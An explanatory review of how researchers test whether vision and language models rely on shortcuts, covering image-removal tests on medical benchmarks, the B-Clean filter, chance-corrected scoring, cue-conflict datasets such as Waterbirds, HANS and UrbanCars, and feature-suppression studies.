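To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. They can then drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this method with silent removal, in which the image is taken away without saying so. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level test covering 30 subjects, it did better after silent removal in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

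The team infer that the model works in two different ways, and that it uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though it had the image. Results from one model are weak evidence for this, and the added instruction could also have made GPT-5.1 more cautious or changed how long it reasoned. Whatever the cause, a designer who screens questions by telling the model to guess without the image will keep some that it can answer without the image.

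The team's proposed filter, *B-Clean*, uses silent removal. Every model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then deletes each question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
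|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but by margins of only about five and ten questions, which could easily be chance. The change in the gap between them is better evidence, because GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro disappeared on the filtered version.

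B-Clean deletes questions that models guess correctly by luck, along with questions that leak their answers. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter would delete about half of a flawless benchmark. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM both have five options, and the filter deleted 77% and 74% of their questions, respectively.

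The filter also skews the questions that remain, because every model got them wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on them, while random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, which is below chance and suggests that it often repeated the wrong answer it had reached from the text. Asadi and colleagues advise using these scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

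### Questions that need the picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of stress tests on medical questions. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each of which combines a short description of a patient with one or more images.

In the first test, they removed the images from 1,141 JAMA and 743 NEJM questions. For the second, they picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and checked that the text contained no clues. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the six models.

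| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

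Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 3.7 points on the JAMA questions and 13.3 points on the NEJM questions. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the questions. Clinicians who separately rated the benchmarks likewise concluded that the text alone is enough to answer most JAMA questions, while answering the NEJM questions requires careful study of the image.

Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions that need the image, but four of the models scored between 33.7% and 37.7% without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or had learned which diagnoses are common. The prompt also told the models to reply with only an option, which left little room to report that the image was missing.

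GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. This was the lowest accuracy in the test, although refusing was the right response to a question nobody could answer. GPT-4o lost only one point on the JAMA questions, so it did not refuse every time an image was missing.

The third test shuffled the answer options on the same 175 questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's did not change. Gu and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models relied on the position of the options. But shuffling also raised GPT-5's score with images from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they attribute partly to random variation. The rise and the drops are about the same size, so random variation could explain the drops as well.

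The fourth test gives clearer evidence. Gu and colleagues kept the correct answer and replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily as more options were replaced.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
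| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Irrelevant options make the questions easier when the images are present, because they are easy to rule out. Without images, the model's accuracy fell to chance even though the correct answer was still on the list, so it must have been getting information from the original set of options. Many of these questions ask only for the diagnosis, so the set of options may be the only thing that identifies a question the model has seen before. Combinations of options could also hint at the answer in other ways, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

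Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" let the models abstain when they couldn't determine the answer, but GPT-5's accuracy without images rose to 42.9%. It seems to have eliminated "Unknown" as a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also improved, by about 8 points each, while o3 lost 3.

Withholding images was associated with a larger loss of accuracy on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in the health professions. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models in 12 configurations. On the medicine exam, the models received the images and got 89.9% of the questions with images right, compared with 96.6% of the others. On the nursing and pharmacy exams, the software sent only the text, and the models got 71.2% of the questions with images right, compared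 with 95.1% of the others.

The gap was 6.7 points with the images and 23.9 points without them. An AI judge attributed 21 of 253 wrong answers to a reliance on visual information, and 20 of those came from the two exams without images. But the team never tested the same question with and without its image, and each gap is based on only 24 image-based questions. The exams themselves may also differ, so García-Hidalgo and colleagues reject a causal interpretation. Without the images, the models still got 71.2% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

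### Drop, ratio and chance-corrected ratio

The same results can look mild or severe depending on how the tester summarises them. On the 175 questions, where chance is 20%, GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the image and 37.71% without it.

- The *drop* is 66.28 − 37.71 = 28.57 points.
- The *ratio* is 37.71 / 66.28 = 0.57.
- The *chance-corrected ratio* is (37.71 − 20) / (66.28 − 20) = 17.71 / 46.28 = 0.38.

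The drop in points doesn't show what share of its above-chance score the model lost. GPT-5 started 46.28 points above chance, so its 28.57-point drop was 62% of the possible loss. For a model that started at 95%, the same drop would be only 38%.

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as the ratio, which lucky guesses can raise. A model that guessed at random without the image would still have a ratio of 0.30, so GPT-5's ratio of 0.57 does not mean that it kept more than half of its ability.

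The chance-corrected ratio is 0 for a model that falls to random guessing and 1 for a model that loses nothing. GPT-5's ratio was 0.38, meaning it kept 38% of its advantage over guessing. But the ratio depends heavily on the figure used for chance. If common sense alone ruled out two of the five options, chance would be 33% and the ratio would fall to 0.13. The ratio is also unstable for a model that barely beats chance with the image, because the denominator is then close to zero.

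Spain's medical exam uses a similar correction. A correct answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so guessing among four options earns nothing on average.

The three measures can also rank models differently, as the results for the 175 questions show.

| Model | Drop (points) | Ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
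| o3 | 24.0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| o4-mini | 25.1 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 0.07 | −0.63 |

o4-mini depends less on images than GPT-5 when measured by the drop, but more when measured by the chance-corrected ratio. o3 and GPT-5 got the same number right without the images, so o3's drop is smaller only because it got fewer right with them. GPT-4o's negative figure comes from its refusals, which all three measures count as wrong answers. Counting correct, wrong and declined answers separately avoids this problem.

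None of the three measures shows what happened to individual questions, either. GPT-5 got 116 of the 175 right with the image and 66 right without it. The image might have corrected 50 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 109 and spoiled 59, since both give the same totals. In the second case, the model would be using the images a great deal, and often badly. Because the tester runs every question both ways, counting the answers that changed in each direction requires no extra runs.

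### What a small drop can mean

A small drop in score can mean that the model was poor at reading the images. DeepSeek-VL2 lost only 5.6 points when Gu and colleagues removed the images from the JAMA questions, but it had scored just 38.2% with them.

Guessing can keep the score up when the answer options are badly written. Always picking the longest option on the Spanish exams would get 34.6% right, compared with 25% by chance. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also cite research in which language models beat chance on multiple-choice questions after the question itself was deleted. This kind of guessing makes images look less important than they are, and correcting for 25% chance removes only part of the effect.

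A model may also have memorised the questions. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about each one during training. New questions are the best protection. GPT-5.2's safety document, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is dated 11 December 2025, before the Spanish exams took place, so the model is unlikely to have memorised their exact wording. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that it may still have seen similar questions from earlier years.

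The remaining possibility is redundancy, where the text and the image each contain enough information to settle the answer. If a patient's history already points to one diagnosis, a doctor who studies the X-ray carefully would also do well without it. Ahmed and colleagues removed images and found that they had helped much more in some subjects than in others, probably in part because of redundancy. When the text is sufficient, removing the image shows that the model can manage without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it is available. To find that out, the tester has to make the text and image disagree, for example by swapping in an image that supports a different answer.

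## Setting the cue against the correct answer

In an intact test, the cue and the core evidence point to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the system used. Removing the cue doesn't fully settle the question, because a system that loses a signal may fall back on a default answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It gave its most frequent answer to 38% of the pairs, and to 65% after the experimenters deleted the nouns. Correcting for this tendency reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9.

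In a conflict test, the answer shows which signal the system followed. Park and colleagues reported two measures for textures that work for any cue. *Conflict accuracy* is the share of conflict cases in which the system gives the answer that the core evidence supports. The *cue-choice rate*, which they called texture choice, is the share in which it gives the cue's answer. A tester needs both because a wrong answer does not always follow the cue. In their digit experiment at a match probability of 0.75, the classifiers got 61.7% of the conflict images wrong. Their answers followed the texture on 31.3% of the images and matched neither signal on 30.4%.

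If a task has only two possible answers and the cue points to the wrong one, every error matches the cue. A system that guesses gets 50% right, so only accuracy well below 50% on these conflict items shows that the system followed the cue.

### Swapping the picture

Removing images did not show whether a model uses a picture when it has one. Gu and colleagues tested this on 40 NEJM questions whose answers depend closely on particular visual features. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option and kept the text of the question and options the same. That option became the correct one, so a model that used the picture should have changed its answer.

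GPT-5 answered 83.3% of questions correctly with the original images and 51.7% with the substitutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini's fell by 34 points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on pairings of image and answer learned in training, and don't combine the image with the text.

The pictures also had a good deal of influence. GPT-5 got 16.7% of the original questions wrong. Even if it had already picked the option that later became correct in all of those cases, it must have switched from the old right answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions (14 of the 40) when only the picture changed.

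The published result doesn't include a cue-choice rate, which would help explain GPT-5's errors. The model was probably answering from the text or from memory if most of its wrong answers were the old diagnosis, and probably misreading the new pictures if they were scattered over the other options. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder, since some show the disease less clearly than others. Forty questions are also too few to rank models whose losses differ by two or three points.

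### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test is older and uses ordinary objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether image networks recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. They first removed one or the other. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a drawing just because its training included no drawings, so the team built images that still looked roughly like photographs.

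The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and oven, and 48 images of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified all these images correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one image in the visual style of another, then gave the objects the textures of other categories. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat covered in elephant skin. The researchers sorted the networks' answers into the same 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

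The *bias ratio* counts only the answers that matched one of the two signals:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The team concluded that networks trained on ImageNet have a strong bias towards texture. They attributed this bias to the training images because training on different images changed it. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

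Cue-conflict testing became the standard way to measure what image networks rely on. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to both the images and the scoring used in these tests.

Kim and colleagues argue that style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly or mix them in equal parts. Some of the textures still contain recognisable shapes. A keyboard repainted in elephant skin is nearly all skin, so the keyboard may not have been visible to a network that answers "elephant". Kim and colleagues showed images to 88 people, who each classified 100 of them, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the older images, from Geirhos and colleagues, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. Some of the human preference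 for shape in the original experiment may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. They had checked that the networks knew the source images, but this could not prevent problems introduced by the blending.

The bias ratio also leaves out how often a network gives either the shape or the texture answer. A network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% has a ratio of 0.8. So does a network that scores 80% and 20%, although the first network gives neither answer on 90% of images. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at textures but no better at shapes.

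The last objection is that the measured shape bias depends on the list of permitted answers. If a network's top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and the scoring considers only cat and dog, its answer is scored as cat even though its first choice was rabbit. Across the older type of network that Geirhos and colleagues tested, the average score on the 1,280 images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all 1,000 classes were permitted, and 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the short list. Taken at face value, those averages give the same networks a shape bias of 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the short list, on the same images.

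Reporting conflict accuracy and cue-choice rate separately, over the full list of classes, would address the complaints about the ratio and the list, but it would not fix the images. Kim and colleagues offer a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that changes all three. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten easiest to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. People checked every image. Kappa rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the same networks now scored 46% and 63% when they could choose from all classes.

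The new score depends on where the correct class falls in the network's full ranking. An image scores 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. The average over the shape images is the network's *shape sensitivity*, and the average over the texture images is its *texture sensitivity*. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which means almost no preference for texture over shape, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with an experiment that suppressed one feature at a time.

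REFINED-BIAS better measures whether a network can read each cue, but it is no longer a conflict test, because each image offers a single cue and the shape and texture images come from different categories. A network could read both cues perfectly and still classify by texture every time they disagreed. Kim and colleagues checked the benchmark partly by comparing its results with what they expected of various training methods, so that agreement is weak evidence. They acknowledge that their shape images may miss three-dimensional form and that nobody has yet removed every trace of shape from a texture.

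This weakens the 2018 claim but doesn't refute all of it. Two networks given the same flawed test had shape biases of 22% and 81%. Bad images alone can't account for that difference, so training data changes which cue a network relies on. But the original percentages make the strength of an ordinary network's preference for texture look much more certain than it is.

### The group that an average hides

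It is easier to decide which signal a model should follow when the conflict is between object and background than when it is between shape and texture, which both belong to the object. A tester can also build the background conflict into an otherwise ordinary dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made one called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, two in which the background agrees with the bird and two in which it conflicts. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

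*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups. A standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The table shows how both can be true, using the group sizes from the training set and illustrative group accuracies that reproduce the two published figures.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
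| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 72.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96% | 21.2 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 85% | 3.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Average | 4,795 | 100% | | 97.3 |

If the network got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would drop by only 0.7 points. If all four groups counted equally, the average in the table would be 85%. The test set has as many birds of each kind on water as on land, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues then weight the results by the training proportions, to show what a developer with ordinary held-out data would see.

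The gap can be much wider. The same kind of network, when its training was stopped early, averaged 93.8% but got 6.7% of its worst group right. With only two possible answers, this means it followed the cue almost every time in that group. The fully trained network classified all its training images correctly, including the rare ones, so checking each group on the training data would not have exposed the fault.

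Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on a network's overall accuracy when only the proportions of the groups change. If a new population contains the same four groups in proportions q₁ to q₄, and the network's accuracies on them are a₁ to a₄, its overall accuracy is the sum of the products qᵢaᵢ, which can't be lower than the smallest aᵢ. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the training methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

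Someone must also know the groups in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises Waterbirds and similar benchmarks for posing a narrow task whose misleading feature the tester has already labelled.

Newer models that never trained on Waterbirds have the same weakness. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, can sort birds into two kinds without further training. *SAGE* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 92.7% for one version and 48.4% on its worst group. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), another version averaged 75.3%, with 47.2% on its worst group. Although the averages differ by 17 points, both versions scored slightly below chance on their worst groups.

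Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also be misled. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four such models of moderate size. They used an image editor to add up to four objects to each of 4,050 photographs in nine classes. Some objects suited the photograph's class, such as a birdcage beside a bird. Others suited a different class, such as a birdcage beside a vehicle, or no class, such as a television.

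Objects that suited the class did little or no harm, while those that suited another class lowered accuracy the most. Any added object clutters the picture, but clutter alone would not produce that pattern. Bae and colleagues also counted the features that the models mentioned in their reasoning. Accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of these features belonged to the added objects, and close to zero when more than half did. Stopping the final answer from drawing on those mentions raised accuracy, so the written reasoning did affect the answer.

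An instruction to identify the main object and use only its features helped a little. It added 0.5 to 1.2 points on the edited photographs and 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds.

### The same words with a different meaning

In language tasks, the cue is often a pattern of words. Many systems that judge whether one sentence implies another were trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these systems answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. They counted how often three versions of this rule held in MNLI's training data.

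| Rule: answer "yes" if the second sentence… | Pair for which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for and against | Cue validity | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 89% | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 95% | 99% | 4% |
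| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 95% | 98% | 16% |

The cue validities apply only to pairs that fit the pattern. The 261 exceptions to the first rule do little to discourage a system from using it, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, and the system can learn to treat negation as a special case while keeping the rule.

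The team's test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs built from 30 templates. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The last two columns of the table show the results for BERT, a leading language model at the time, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so scores of 4% and 16% mean that BERT was following the rules. It got none of the pairs right when the sentences only swapped the two people, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

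An overall score hides how poorly a model does when the cue misleads it. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test with BERT, which scored 52.4% on the whole of HANS, about what guessing would give. On the pairs where word overlap misleads, it scored 9.5%, with a spread of nearly 10 points either way.

McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT failed mainly because its training data contained too few examples that contradicted the cue. When they added examples of all 30 templates to the training data, BERT scored 100%. When they held some templates back, BERT got every swapped pair right without having trained on that template, but got none of the misleading passive sentences right. The extra examples had taught it some grammar that carried over to new templates, but also patterns specific to the templates it trained on.

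HANS relies on a device that works with almost any question. The tester writes two examples that differ in one fact, so that the same wording leads to different answers:

- The judge was paid by the actor. Did the actor pay the judge?
- The actor was paid by the judge. Did the actor pay the judge?

The two versions of the question use the same words, but the correct answer is "yes" for only one of them. The system gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A system that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. Researchers call such question pairs *contrast pairs* or *counterfactual pairs*.

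*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) automates this for multiple-choice questions. A language model changes each question as little as possible so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct, while the options stay the same. The tester then checks whether the model under test switches to the new option. The method resembles the picture swap of Gu and colleagues and has a similar weakness, because the rewritten question may be harder or wrong.

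Comparing pairs can also show instability that an average hides. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a series of edits to logic questions barely changed most models' accuracy, but individual answers kept flipping. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before it answers, still flipped answers on a hard set of questions but was very stable on an easier one.

BERT dates from 2018, and its scores are a poor guide to today's largest models, but small recent models can still pick up the same word-overlap rule. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on MNLI pairs in which word overlap predicted the answer 99% of the time. The model scored 95.8% where the cue helped and 81.1% on a balanced set. If half of the balanced pairs agreed with the cue and the model did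 equally well on those, it got about 66% of the pairs that contradicted the cue right. That is a much milder failure than BERT's, even though the training data was more biased than ordinary MNLI.

All these tests start from a cue that somebody has thought of. Another inference test, ANLI, instead uses sentences that people write to fool a current model, and other people check the ones that succeed. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that in each round the writers face a stronger model, trained on the previous round's examples. This method finds failures that no tester predicted, but it doesn't identify the cue behind them.

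### When curing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds contains one planted cue, but ordinary images contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the training images.

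A common remedy is *group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues developed. It concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and it needs labels for the cue. Li and colleagues ran it with labels for both cues, for the background alone, and for the object alone. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Ordinary mix | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
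|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |

The standard network loses a modest amount of accuracy when one cue conflicts with the car, but falls far below the 50% expected from guessing when both do. Labelling the background largely removes the reliance on backgrounds, but lowers accuracy with a conflicting object from 86.4% to 69.1%. Labelling the object instead reduces the reliance on objects and makes the network less accurate when the background conflicts. In both cases, a tester who checked only the labelled cue would see a clear success. Labelling still helped somewhat overall, raising accuracy when both cues conflict by 11 or 12 points.

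Methods that target no particular cue can also improve accuracy against one misleading cue and reduce it against another. CutMix, a popular technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised accuracy to 91.8% on images with a conflicting object but lowered it to 51.6% on images with a conflicting background.

Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. When the team laid a similar watermark over every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Geirhos and colleagues had proposed repainting training images in other styles to reduce texture bias, but this leaves the watermark visible. In a test that retrained only the network's last layer,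 using repainted images reduced the accuracy lost to altered textures by about five points but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36.

The six-point difference is weak evidence, because it amounts to only three of the validation set's 50 carton photographs. The differences on UrbanCars are far larger and provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues' remedy, which trains a separate final layer for each known cue, kept the drop in accuracy on UrbanCars below six points even when both cues conflicted with the correct answer. However, the remedy requires a list of the cues, and such a list would not have included the ImageNet watermark before the team noticed it.

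## Suppressing one feature and keeping the rest

To measure how much accuracy a network loses when a feature such as texture is weakened, a tester weakens that feature and leaves the rest of the image as intact as possible. A conflict test doesn't measure this loss, because it shows only which of two cues the network follows when they disagree. Weakening a feature also produces images unlike anything in the training data, so when accuracy falls on blurred photographs, the network may have relied on the fine detail, or it may handle blur poorly.

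### Shape, texture and colour

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used suppression to re-examine the 2018 finding of Geirhos and colleagues. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image.) They argue that a network may follow texture in a conflict because texture is conspicuous there, and not because the network depends on it. So they suppressed three features separately, with two transformations for each:

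- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of square tiles and either shuffled the tiles or rotated each one in place.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges, or Gaussian blur, which smooths everything.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale or shuffled its red, green and blue channels.

A 3×3 shuffle breaks up an object's overall outline, which the team calls global shape. A 6×6 shuffle also breaks up its parts, or local shape.

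The team checked on 800 ImageNet photographs that the shape and texture transformations worked as intended. They computed a texture score from two measures of fine detail and a shape score from two measures of how well the edges matched the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. Gaussian blur removed more of both, leaving 35% of the texture score and 66% of the shape score. The 6×6 shuffle left 100% of the texture score and 18% of the shape score.

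The shape test was therefore much harsher than the texture test. The 100% figure also needs careful interpretation because the team capped the texture measures at the original's level. Shuffling the tiles creates sharp new borders, and the capped measures cannot register that added detail.

Twenty people then classified 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or one with its global shape, local shape, texture or colour suppressed. The image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and the person clicked on one of the 16 category names or on "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The table gives Burgert and colleagues' *relative accuracy*, which is accuracy on the suppressed images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

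| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

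The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture faded and 28% when small tiles broke up local shape. People also found the small tiles hardest, but kept 76% of their accuracy. The network's figure was low partly because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above one half. When the team accepted the network's most likely category instead, the network kept 36%, still less than half the human figure.

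A network that classified by texture alone should do well on shuffled tiles, since a tile of fur still shows fur. The drop to 28% is therefore strong evidence against the idea that these networks use little but texture. It does not measure how much they need shape relative to texture, because the filter left about half of the texture in place. It is also consistent with the conflict result, because a network can follow texture whenever the two cues disagree and still classify by shape when texture is weak. At most, the claim of texture bias still holds for what older networks prefer when the cues conflict, and the flaws that Kim and colleagues found in the conflict images weaken even that.

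Training mattered more than the type of network. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, yet modern training more than doubled accuracy under local shape suppression. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training already alters images in ways that resemble tile shuffling, which may partly explain the higher accuracy.

The team also trained a fresh ResNet-50 on each of five medical and five satellite collections. Because these have different numbers of classes, relative accuracy here means the chance-corrected ratio, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for no loss. Suppressing local shape hurt these networks less than it hurt networks that classify everyday photographs. Satellite networks depended most on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Medical networks depended more on colour, though the pattern varied. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy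 on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference on retinas and skin, and removing colour could not affect accuracy on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. A large loss shows that a network relies on a feature, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether it should. In stained tissue, for example, colour can be part of the diagnosis.

### When the edit causes the error

The effect of strange-looking inputs can be much larger than the effect under study. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50. It classified a partly hidden flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. With half of each image hidden, its answers were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Its answers changed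 quickly even when the team hid the least relevant squares first.

Jain and colleagues call this distortion *missingness bias*. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example in which a network correctly found a brain tumour, then answered "healthy" after they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The usual measure compares how often the network predicts each class c on masked images, p′(c), with how often it does so on the originals, p(c):

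bias = Σ p′(c) log₂ (p′(c) / p(c))

If a network answers "healthy" on half of the original scans and on 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. The measure assumes that masking should leave the mix of answers unchanged. If the masks cover some of the tumours, though, some of the shift towards "healthy" is reasonable.

One remedy is to train a new network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach as *ROAR* ("remove and retrain") to test methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a network. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trains a network from scratch on the result, and compares its accuracy with that of a network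 trained and tested on images in which random pixels were replaced instead.

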